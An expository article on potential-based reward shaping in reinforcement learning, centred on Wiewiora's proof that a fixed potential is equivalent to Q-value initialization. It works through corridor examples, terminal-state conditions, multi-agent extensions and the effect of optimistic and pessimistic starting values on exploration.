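# Potential-based reward shaping and Q-value initialization: when they are equivalent and why changing potentials break the equivalence

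## Q-learning, shaping rewards and potentials

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers can speed this up with reward shaping, which adds rewards that hint at good behaviour. In potential-based reward shaping, the version with the firmest theory, the designer assigns each situation a number called its potential and rewards the agent according to how the potential changes. A designer can also build the hints into the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, which is called Q-value initialization. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the two techniques have the same effect for a simple class of learners, as long as the potential stays fixed. The proof does not cover the many later methods that revise the potential during training.

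### The learning problem

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A run through the process yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of the run is their discounted sum:

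r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

Write Q*(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew Q* could simply pick the action with the largest value in each state. Q-learning estimates Q* from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry, the Q-value Q(s,a), for each pair of state and action. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it revises a single entry:

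Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the old estimate is 0.5. The agent receives no reward and moves to a state where the best Q-value is 0.8. The better-informed estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the error is 0.22 and the old estimate rises to 0.522.

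The table needs starting values before the first update. Q-learning converges to the optimal values whatever the starting values are, provided that α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, as Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The agent therefore has to explore, most commonly through ε-greedy choice, in which it picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value.

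### Sparse rewards and badly chosen bonuses

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses a typical scheme, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. Such rewards are called sparse, and they make learning slow, as a small example shows.

In a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal beyond C. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a table initialized to zero, every update before the agent first reaches the goal adds 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. All actions keep the same value, so an agent that breaks ties at random wanders. The first arrival raises C's entry for stepping right to 0.1. If the agent then walks straight to the goal on its second run, B's entry becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. A third straight run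 raises A's entry to 0.00081, where the true value is 0.81. Each run carries information about the goal back by one cell, and in a large maze the first arrival may take an enormous number of steps.

The obvious remedy is to reward progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the part that headed away.

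Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, quantified the same fault in small grid worlds. Their deliberately naive bonus rewarded every move closer to the goal but had no penalty for moving away. An agent that moved back and forth forever between two neighbouring cells could collect a discounted bonus of about 2.0, while the task reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned the task.

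### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that an agent cannot farm. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state, and on every move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the task's own reward, the shaping reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to higher potential usually gives a positive shaping reward, and a move back gives a negative one. The online teaching notes *Reward shaping* work through an example on a grid four cells wide and three high, where the potential is 1 − d/5 and d is the distance to the goal. From a cell with potential 0.6, stepping right leads to potential 0.8 and gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12. Stepping left gives −0.24, and bumping into a wall gives −0.06. With α = 0.1 and a table of zeros, one trial of each action leaves Q-values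 of 0.012 for right, −0.024 for left and −0.006 for each of the two blocked directions. The table already ranks the step towards the goal highest and the step away from it lowest, although the agent has never seen the goal.

The reason these payments cannot mislead the agent in the long run is that they cancel along any path. Consider a run of n steps through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with original return U. Its shaped return is the sum, over steps i from 0 to n − 1, of

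γⁱ [ rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ) ]

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice. The step that enters s₁ contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the step that leaves it contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens at s₂, with γ² in place of γ, and so on down the path. Only the two ends survive:

shaped return = U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum. If the run never ends, the middle term goes to zero as γⁿ shrinks, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the run ends, the middle term is zero when the final state has potential zero. In both cases the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀).

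We can check this in the corridor. Let A, B and C have potentials 1, 2 and 3, let the goal have potential 0, and keep γ = 0.9. Walking straight from A to the goal earns shaping rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and −3, whose discounted sum is 0.8 + 0.63 − 2.43 = −1, which is −Φ(A). An agent that goes from A to B, back to A, and then to the goal earns 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, 0.7 and −3, whose discounted sum is also −1.

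A Q-value is an expected return from a given state, so the same subtraction applies to it. For the optimal values,

shaped Q*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. (The teaching notes print Q + Φ, but their own derivation gives Q − Φ.) Because this offset is the same for every action in a state, it does not change how those actions rank. The shaped task and the original therefore have the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance.

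Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, derives the result a second way, from the Bellman equation, in which Q*(s,a) equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the best Q* value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The same identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The derivation also suggests that the optimal value of each state would be a good choice for Φ(s), because the optimal value of every state in the shaped task would then be zero.

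### Which other bonuses are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear transformation may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). For any bonus that is not potential-based, there is an environment in which it changes the optimal policy, but it may not do so in a particular environment.

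In the corridor, for instance, suppose that each step to the right earns an extra 0.01 and steps to the left earn nothing extra. No potential generates this bonus, but it is safe here because an agent that moved back and forth forever would collect only 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 0.05, while walking from A to the goal is worth at least 0.81. The designer has to know the corridor to establish this. Grześ similarly observes that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can tune a bonus so that its expected size is the same for every state and action, which preserves the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Potential-based shaping is special because it preserves optimal policies without any knowledge of the task.

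### Why terminal states need potential zero

Tasks with an end point are divided into episodes, each of which stops in a terminal state. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), but its actions affect where an episode ends, so they can change the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the telescoped sum.

Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. If γ = 0.9 and the agent is in a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to take the first exit even though its original reward is lower. The same happens for any γ above 10/99.

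His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops. The shaping reward on the last step is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before the last, and this offsets any gain or loss from earlier changes in potential. A state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary potential in another episode that passes through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero instead, but he shows that this fails because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the exits. The remedy also fits how Q-learning treats terminal states. The agent takes no actions and earns no reward there, so the algorithm fixes their value at zero with or without shaping, and the identity between shaped and original values can hold there only if Φ is also zero.

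Experimenters often stop an episode after a set number of steps, and researchers disagree about what the potential should be at such a cut-off. Grześ, followed by Müller and Kudenko, sets it to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential, arguing that the state is not truly terminal. They bound the resulting error, which is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps. The potential at the cut-off must be zero if the learner counts nothing after that point, but the ordinary potential is correct if the learner adds an estimate of the reward it would have gone on to collect.

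### Optimal policies and the course of learning

Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the question of when a solution of the shaped task also solves the original from the question of when the shaped task is easier to solve. Telescoping answers the first question. Theory has offered much less on the second, and a potential can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still make the task harder to solve. The teaching notes illustrate this by reversing the sign of a sensible potential, so that it pushes the agent away from the goal. Q-learning on a small grid still reached a nearly optimal policy, but took longer than it did without shaping.

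Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials designed to help agents cross a grid through the single gap in a line of lava. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm for neural networks. One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other measured the shortest walkable path. Agents with the path-based potential learned faster than agents without shaping, while the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. The evidence is modest because each condition had only ten runs and at least one comparison barely reached significance (p = 0.0499).

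The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training, and its value of zero at terminal states may explain why. Both potentials were negative everywhere except at terminal states, and lava is terminal. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards sum to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so they never make dying optimal. But early in training, the agent can't yet accurately estimate returns over whole episodes, and a large immediate reward can draw it into the lava.

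Policy invariance does not constrain an agent's transient behaviour, which is what the agent does and how fast it learns before its Q-values converge. During that period, the current Q-values determine where the agent goes, and therefore what it experiences and which Q-values it updates next. A potential affects learning through this loop. Whether initial Q-values could produce the same course of learning depends on whether the potential stays fixed.

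## The 2003 proof that a fixed potential acts as a set of starting values

Wiewiora's proof, published in a four-page research note, uses little more than the Q-learning update rule. He compared two learners on the same task, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its table. He showed that the same experience changes both tables by the same amount, and that the two learners therefore behave alike under the usual rules for choosing actions.

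### The two learners

The shaped learner, L, starts with a table Q₀(s,a). The entries may all be zero, but the proof works for any starting table. At every step L receives the task's own reward r plus the shaping reward F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The initialized learner, L′, receives r alone and starts with

Q′₀(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s)

All the actions in a state get the same addition, so if Q₀ is zero everywhere, L′ starts with no preference between them, just as L does. The potential begins to influence either learner's choices only after updates have compared one state with another. An easy mistake is to fill each entry with the shaping reward for that move instead, so that steps towards the goal start out higher than steps away from it. The resulting learner has preferences before its first step and does not match L.

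Wiewiora writes an experience as ⟨s, a, r, s′⟩: the learner took action a in state s, received the task reward r and arrived in s′. He then splits each current Q-value into its starting value and the total change so far, which he marks with Δ:

Q(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + ΔQ(s,a)

Q′(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ′(s,a)

His theorem about updates states that if L and L′ have gone through the same sequence of experiences, then ΔQ(s,a) = ΔQ′(s,a) for every state and action.

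### The induction

The proof is by induction on the number of experiences. It shows that the claim holds before any experience, and that if it holds after some number of experiences, it also holds after one more. The base case holds because neither table has changed yet, so both Δ terms are zero everywhere.

Now suppose that ΔQ and ΔQ′ agree everywhere, and let both learners process the experience ⟨s, a, r, s′⟩. The error that L computes is

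δ = r + F(s,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Writing out F and the Q-values gives

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

L′ has no F in its error:

δ′ = r + γ max Q′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a)

Its Q-values contain the potentials, however. Because ΔQ′ equals ΔQ by assumption, the same expansion gives

δ′ = r + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s,a)

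Inside the maximum, Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′. It raises all the candidates equally and cannot change which of them is largest, so it can move outside the maximum, where the factor γ turns it into γΦ(s′). The term −Φ(s) is already there, because the update subtracts the old estimate and the old estimate contains Φ(s). Collecting terms,

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

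This is exactly δ. The whole shaping reward has reappeared in the error of L′, although L′ never received it. Both learners multiply the same error by the same α and add the result to the same entry, so ΔQ and ΔQ′ still agree. At every point in learning, then,

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

This gives another way to prove policy invariance for Q-learning. L′ is an ordinary Q-learner on the original task, so under the usual conditions its table converges to Q*. The table of L is always lower by Φ(s), so it converges to Q* − Φ, the same values that the telescoping sum gives. The theorem also holds after every update, so it applies even to a learner that never converges, for instance because α never shrinks or because the learner never tries some of the actions.

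### Three updates in the corridor

The corridor from the previous section has cells A, B and C with potentials 1, 2 and 3, and a goal with potential 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and let L's table start at zero. Then L′ starts with both actions at 1 in A, 2 in B and 3 in C. Both learners step right from A to B, left back to A, and right to B again, without any reward from the task.

| Move | Error of L | Error of L′ | New entry of L | New entry of L′ |
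|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| B to A | −1.1 + 0.9 × 0.08 − 0 = −1.028 | 0.9 × 1.08 − 2 = −1.028 | −0.1028 | 1.8972 |
| A to B | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.08 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 2 − 1.08 = 0.72 | 0.152 | 1.152 |

In the error of L, the first number on each line is the shaping reward. On the second move, L receives a penalty of 1.1 for stepping back. L′ receives no penalty, but its old estimate for stepping left from B was 2 and the best discounted value in A is only 0.972, so it lowers the entry by the same 0.1028 as L. After each update, the entry for A is exactly 1 higher in the table of L′ than in the table of L, and the entry for B is 2 higher.

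### From equal updates to equal behaviour

The two learners' Q-values change by equal amounts but differ by Φ(s) in each state, so the learners behave alike only if this difference does not affect how they choose actions. Wiewiora defines an advantage-based policy as one whose action probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the Q-values there. Adding the same number to every action's value leaves such a policy unchanged. Greedy choice, which always takes the action with the highest value, is advantage-based, as are ε-greedy choice and Boltzmann softmax. Softmax gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value multiplies every exponential by exp(Φ(s)/τ), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

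It follows that, after the same experiences, two learners with the same advantage-based policy choose their next action with the same probabilities, which is his theorem about behaviour. In the corridor, both learners are now in B. L has Q-values of 0 for stepping right and −0.1028 for stepping left, while L′ has 2 and 1.8972. If they are greedy, both step right. With softmax and τ = 1, both step right with a probability of about 52.6 per cent.

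Both theorems assume that L and L′ have had the same experiences. That looks like a serious restriction, because a learner's actions largely determine what it experiences. Chaining the theorems removes the problem. Before the first step neither learner has experienced anything, so they choose the first action with the same probabilities. The environment responds to the state and the action, regardless of the table behind the choice, so each possible first experience is also equally likely for both. Whichever one occurs, the tables afterwards still differ by exactly Φ(s), which makes the probabilities of the second action equal too, and the argument repeats. Formally, the probability of a whole history is a product with one term for each step t:

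π(aₜ | history so far) × P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

By the theorem about behaviour, L and L′ have the same π. They also have the same P because they share an environment. Every possible course of learning is therefore equally probable for both.

The equality is between probabilities, so single runs of L and L′ can still differ by chance, as two runs of L can. If both use the same random numbers, they make the same moves, apart from rounding errors. A comparison of their learning curves should count only the task's own reward, because L also receives the shaping reward.

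### What the proof uses each assumption for

The equivalence rests on several conditions, some of which Wiewiora's note leaves implicit.

- The table has one entry for each pair of state and action. An update then changes that entry and leaves the rest alone, so equal errors mean equal changes everywhere. In a neural network, a single update shifts many values at once, by amounts that depend on weights that L and L′ need not share.
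- One Φ applies throughout. The potentials in each shaping reward have to match those in the starting table of L′, and the designer fills that table only once.
- F and the update rule use the same γ. L′ produces γΦ(s′) by discounting the value of the next state, so the term always carries the learner's own discount factor. If a designer drops γ from the shaping reward and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), then on the first move in the corridor L has an error of 1, while L′ still has 0.8.
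- Both learners use the same α, since equal errors give equal changes only if the learners correct the same fraction of them. The rate may shrink over time or vary between entries, as long as it does so identically for both.
- Terminal states have potential zero. Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at zero, so L′ has no way of producing a nonzero γΦ(s′) on the last step. On the move from C to the goal, with a task reward of 1 and C's entries still at their starting values, both learners have an error of −2. If the goal had potential 4, the error of L would be 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 1.6, and that of L′ would still be −2. Wiewiora does not mention this condition, but Müller and Kudenko present it as a consequence of his result.
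- The policy is advantage-based. Only the theorem about behaviour needs this, since the theorem about updates holds however the learners choose their actions.

Proportional selection violates the last condition. It chooses each action with a probability equal to the action's Q-value divided by the sum of the Q-values in that state. After the three moves above, L's Q-values in A are 0 for stepping left and 0.152 for stepping right, so it would step right every time. The values for L′ are 1 and 1.152, so it would step right only 53.5 per cent of the time. Their experiences and tables would then diverge.

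An advantage-based policy is needed for the claim that two learners behave identically while they learn. It is not needed for the weaker claim of policy invariance, which concerns which policies are optimal in a task, because that does not depend on how a learner picks its actions. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) therefore overstates the condition's reach when it claims that all the proofs about potential-based shaping need such a policy, including the original one by Ng, Harada and Russell.

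The proof also requires the shaping reward to enter the update unchanged. Reward clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range before the learner uses it, therefore breaks the equivalence. With a range from −1 to 1, the penalty of 1.1 on the corridor's second move shrinks to 1, and the error of L becomes −0.928. L′ received a reward of zero on that move, which clipping does not change, so its error is still −1.028.

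### Adding a constant to every reward

The equivalence also explains what happens when a designer adds the same constant c to every reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that this is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state:

Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1)

The shaping reward is then γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c on every move. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the potential is −1, so adding 0.1 to the reward at every step has the same effect as lowering all the starting values by 1. Over an endless sequence of steps, the extra rewards raise the true value of every state by 1, so a table that starts at zero is 1 lower relative to the true values than it would be without them.

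In a task with an end point, the terminal state needs potential zero, so the shaping reward on the last step must be 0 − (−1) = 1 rather than 0.1. This makes up for the extra rewards the learner would have received if the episode had continued forever. If the designer gives 0.1 on the last step as well, the learner gains by prolonging the episode, and the optimal policy can change. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues' earlier analysis of constant reward shifts lacks this terminal condition.

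### Sarsa, state values and eligibility traces

Wiewiora published a proof only for Q-learning. He stated that the result also holds for Sarsa, for other temporal-difference methods (algorithms that, like Q-learning, correct an estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one) and for versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces. Proving these cases requires only small changes to the Q-learning proof.

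Sarsa replaces the maximum over next actions with the value of the action that the learner takes next. Every entry for s′ in the table of L′ contains Φ(s′), so the term γΦ(s′) appears whichever action is taken. Each recorded experience must include the next action, and the rest of the induction is unchanged.

Some temporal-difference methods keep one value V(s) per state instead of a Q-value per action. For these methods, the matching learner without shaping starts with Φ(s) added to each state's initial value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the equivalence as initializing V(s) to Φ(s) and limits it to the tabular case.

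With eligibility traces, the learner keeps a fading record of the entries it has recently visited, and each new error updates all of them in proportion to how recent the visits were. If L and L′ have had the same experiences, their records are the same, and their errors are equal for the reasons already given, so each recorded entry changes by the same amount in both tables.

In each of these cases, the proof relies on one property of the update. If all the action values in the next state rise by some amount, the learner's estimate of that state's value rises by the same amount. This holds whether the estimate is the maximum of those action values or the value of a single chosen action.

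### Several agents learning at once

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the equivalence to tasks in which several agents learn at the same time. Each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy no longer applies.

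The induction still holds with several agents because it never uses the transition probabilities. It takes the sequence of experiences as given and tracks only how each one changes the two tables. Devlin and Kudenko extend the record of an experience to include the actions and rewards of all n agents, then repeat Wiewiora's algebra for one of them. The other agents respond to that agent's actions and cannot see its table, so replacing a shaped agent with the matching initialized one makes no difference to them. The group therefore has the same chance of ending up in any particular pattern of behaviour.

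Starting values can matter more when several agents learn together than when one learns alone. A poor potential only slows a single Q-learner, but a group may settle into any of several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but it can influence which one the agents reach.

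They demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch with a reward of 9, or to a state in which both agents must pick the same action. The reward there is 10 for a match and -10 for a mismatch. In 100 repetitions, agents without shaping settled on the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. Agents always settled on it when the potentials rose along the path to a match, but never when the high potential was moved to the mismatch state. In that case they settled on the safe branch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium and potential-based shaping could not make it one. Agents settled on a mismatch only when they received a large bonus for every mismatch, which was not potential-based.

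The experiment compared different potentials but did not compare shaped agents with initialized ones, so the evidence for the equivalence is the proof. Grześ observed a gap in that proof: Devlin and Kudenko had not required terminal states to have potential zero. He showed that if the same game stops after two moves and the mismatch state has a large enough potential, heading for a mismatch becomes a new equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko's own episodes had three action choices, and their agents did not settle on a mismatch. Setting the terminal potential to zero repairs the theorem.

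Devlin and Kudenko add that similar proofs are possible for algorithms that learn a value for each combination of the agents' actions, such as Minimax-Q and Nash-Q, but they do not write out the proofs. The claim is plausible because adding Φ(s) to the value of every combination in a state raises the value of the game played there by Φ(s), just as it raises the maximum in ordinary Q-learning.

### Wiewiora's advice and the cases he left open

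For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora concluded that designers should add the potential to the initial Q-table instead of changing the learning algorithm. This takes one addition per entry before learning begins, whereas shaping requires two potentials at every step. It also avoids two of the mistakes described above, using a different γ for shaping than for learning and forgetting the terminal potential. Shaping remains useful when a designer controls the rewards but cannot modify the learner.

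He also warned that the potential should be chosen as carefully as starting values, because values that start too low can make an agent extremely slow to find a goal for the first time.

The advice does not carry over directly to continuous states, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, because no table can hold an entry for every state. The learner has to represent its values with a formula, which may be unable to express the potential. Suppose a learner's estimates can only rise or fall in a straight line with position, while the designer's potential has a dip around an obstacle. No setting of the learner's weights reproduces the dip, but the designer can still compute the shaping reward F from the potential and give it to the learner. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might benefit learners with such restricted representations because any function of the state can serve as a potential.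 He offered no theorem for these learners and left a careful analysis to future research.

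## What starting values do to early exploration

Wiewiora proved that a learner with a fixed potential explores exactly as an unshaped learner would if its table started at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Researchers had already studied the effect of starting values, which depends largely on whether they are optimistic (above the true values Q*) or pessimistic (below them).

### Two starts in the corridor

In the same corridor without shaping, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal beyond C and 0 for every other move. Stepping left from A bumps it into a wall. With γ = 0.9, the true Q-values lie between 0.729 and 1. The agent learns with α = 0.1 and is purely greedy, breaking ties at random.

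Suppose every entry starts at −1. The agent steps right from A, and the error is 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1, so that entry rises to −0.99. In B it happens to step left, and that entry rises to −0.9891. In both cells the action it has tried now has a higher value than the one it has not, so it walks between A and B forever. The two entries rise towards 0, while the untried step from B to C stays at −1. The agent reaches the goal only if its first choice is correct in all three cells, which has a probability of 1/8. In a corridor of n cells the probability is 1/2ⁿ. An ε-greedy agent can leave the loop through random moves, but its greedy moves take it back towards the higher entries, so in a long corridor it may need many random steps towards the goal close together.

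When every entry starts at 1, stepping right from A gives an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the entry falls to 0.99. If the agent then steps left from B, that entry falls to 0.99 too. Back in A, it prefers the untried left step, bumps into the wall once or twice, and goes right again. In B, the untried right step is still at 1, so the agent takes it. Trying an action lowers its value, which pushes the agent towards actions it hasn't tried.

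Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values* (2006), derived the general rule. Let r be the reward for an ordinary step and Q∞ = r/(1 − γ) the value of receiving r forever. If all entries start at Q₀, the first update on an ordinary step changes the entry to

Q₀ + α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Q₀)

If the initial Q-values are above Q∞, visiting a state makes it less attractive, which leads to systematic exploration. If they are below Q∞, visiting a state makes it more attractive, and the agent ends up "moving round in circles". If they equal Q∞, visiting a state doesn't change how attractive it is, and the agent wanders at random until it finds the goal.

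This early behaviour depends on whether the starting values are above or below Q∞, which is 0 in the corridor. Starting values of 0.1 are pessimistic by the usual definition, since the true values are at least 0.729, but the first try of each ordinary action still lowers its entry. Until the agent first reaches the goal, its table contains no information about the goal's reward, so it explores as it would in a task with no goal.

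Matignon and colleagues tested this in a 20 × 20 maze where each move had a 0.6 probability of going in the intended direction. On average over 50 runs, agents whose Q-values started above 0 found the goal faster in the first trials than agents whose Q-values started at 0. They later took more steps per trial because they kept exploring, and the effect grew with the starting value. The paper gives no results for starting values below 0 because agents with those values took too long to reach the goal.

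### How long the first discovery can take

Earlier work had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need exponential time to find a goal, even in a deterministic environment. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either penalizing the agent for each action or changing the starting values is alone enough to make the problem tractable. Wiewiora, whose warning about badly chosen potentials rests on this work, summarised it as showing that starting values below the optimal ones can make the time to first find the goal exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

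Koenig and Simmons's earlier workshop paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), gives explicit bounds for a greedy Q-learner with α = 1 that starts at zero and receives −1 for every action. Zero is optimistic here because every true value outside the goal is negative. The worst-case number of steps to the goal is polynomial, growing as n³, where n is the number of states. In their hardest example, a corridor, one action per state leads forward and the others lead back to earlier states. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and has to walk forward again after each one, which can take (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 steps for 100 states. No method that starts without knowing the actions' effects has a better worst-case growth rate over all such environments, although an agent that builds a map can do better in some of them.

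The two remedies from 1996 are closely related because subtracting a constant from every reward has the same effect as raising all the starting values, provided terminal states keep a potential of zero.

The polynomial guarantee requires deterministic outcomes. Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (2005), explain that with random outcomes, a few unlucky samples can push the estimated value of a good action below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try it again. They proved that optimistic starting values and a small enough constant learning rate α keep the estimates from falling far below the true values, with high probability after each update. This justifies greedy exploration to some extent but does not bound the learning time.

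Their experiments show that optimism can help or hurt. One task was a chain with a reward of 10 at one end and an easily reached reward of 1 at the other. Pessimistic ε-greedy learners quickly settled on the smaller reward and took so long to escape that purely random exploration did better. Optimistic learners were faster by a factor that grew exponentially with the length of the chain. In a second task with only one goal, learners with nonzero pessimistic values beat the optimistic ones, whose estimates had further to fall.

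### Adding a constant to a potential

A potential can rank states correctly and satisfy every condition for policy invariance, yet still produce a pessimistic learner. A common choice is minus the distance to the goal, which gives −3 in A, −2 in B, −1 in C and 0 at the goal. Stepping right from A then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, while bumping into the wall earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. If the table starts at zero and a greedy agent happens to bump first, the entry for bumping rises to 0.03 while the entry for stepping right stays at 0, so the agent keeps bumping and never leaves A.

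Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state can repair this. On an ordinary step, the new shaping reward is

γ[Φ(s′) + c] − [Φ(s) + c] = F(s,s′) − c(1 − γ)

On a step into a terminal state, whose potential remains zero, it is

0 − [Φ(s) + c] = F(s,s′) − c

Adding a constant c to the potential of every nonterminal state doesn't change the optimal policies, because terminal states still have potential zero. But when the potentials are used as starting Q-values, the shift raises each of those values by c, which sets how optimistic the learner is.

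With c = 4, the potentials become 1, 2 and 3, the values used for the corridor in earlier sections. Ordinary shaping rewards fall by 0.4, so the step right from A earns 0.8 and a bump earns −0.1. The agent no longer gets stuck at the wall, but the shaping reward for the last step falls by 4. The total reward for that step, including the 1 for reaching the goal, is 1 − 3 = −2, so the first arrival makes the step into the goal look bad, and the agent needs further experience to correct this. The equivalent unshaped learner starts with a value of 3 for a step that is worth only 1.

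Scaling the potentials solves the problem in this example. Potentials of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give shaped rewards of 0.2 for stepping right from A, −0.025 for a bump, and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for reaching the goal. All three have the right sign for a table that starts at zero.

### Why a perfect potential can fail

The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s,a) available there. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has a true shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one. Starting values can explain why this shaping helps. Having only nonzero values left to learn does not explain it, because, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) points out, an agent cannot know in advance which actions have a value of zero.

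In the corridor, V* is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B and 1 in C. The table below shows the error when the agent first tries each action, with all entries still at the same starting value. The reward column is the sum of the task and shaping rewards.

| Action | Reward | Error, start at −1 | Error, start at 0 | Error, start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Left from A | −0.081 | 0.019 | −0.081 | −0.181 |
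| Right from B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Left from B | −0.171 | −0.071 | −0.171 | −0.271 |
| Right from C, to goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the values start at 0, a greedy agent makes each mistake at most once, because the value of a wrong action falls below zero and the value of the right one does not. If they start at −1, bumping into the wall in A produces a positive error, which raises that action's value, so the agent can again get stuck there. If they start at 1, the values of even correct actions fall, and the agent has to try every action repeatedly. The equivalent unshaped learners start at V*, V* − 1 and V* + 1 respectively, and only V* gives the best action in each state its correct value.

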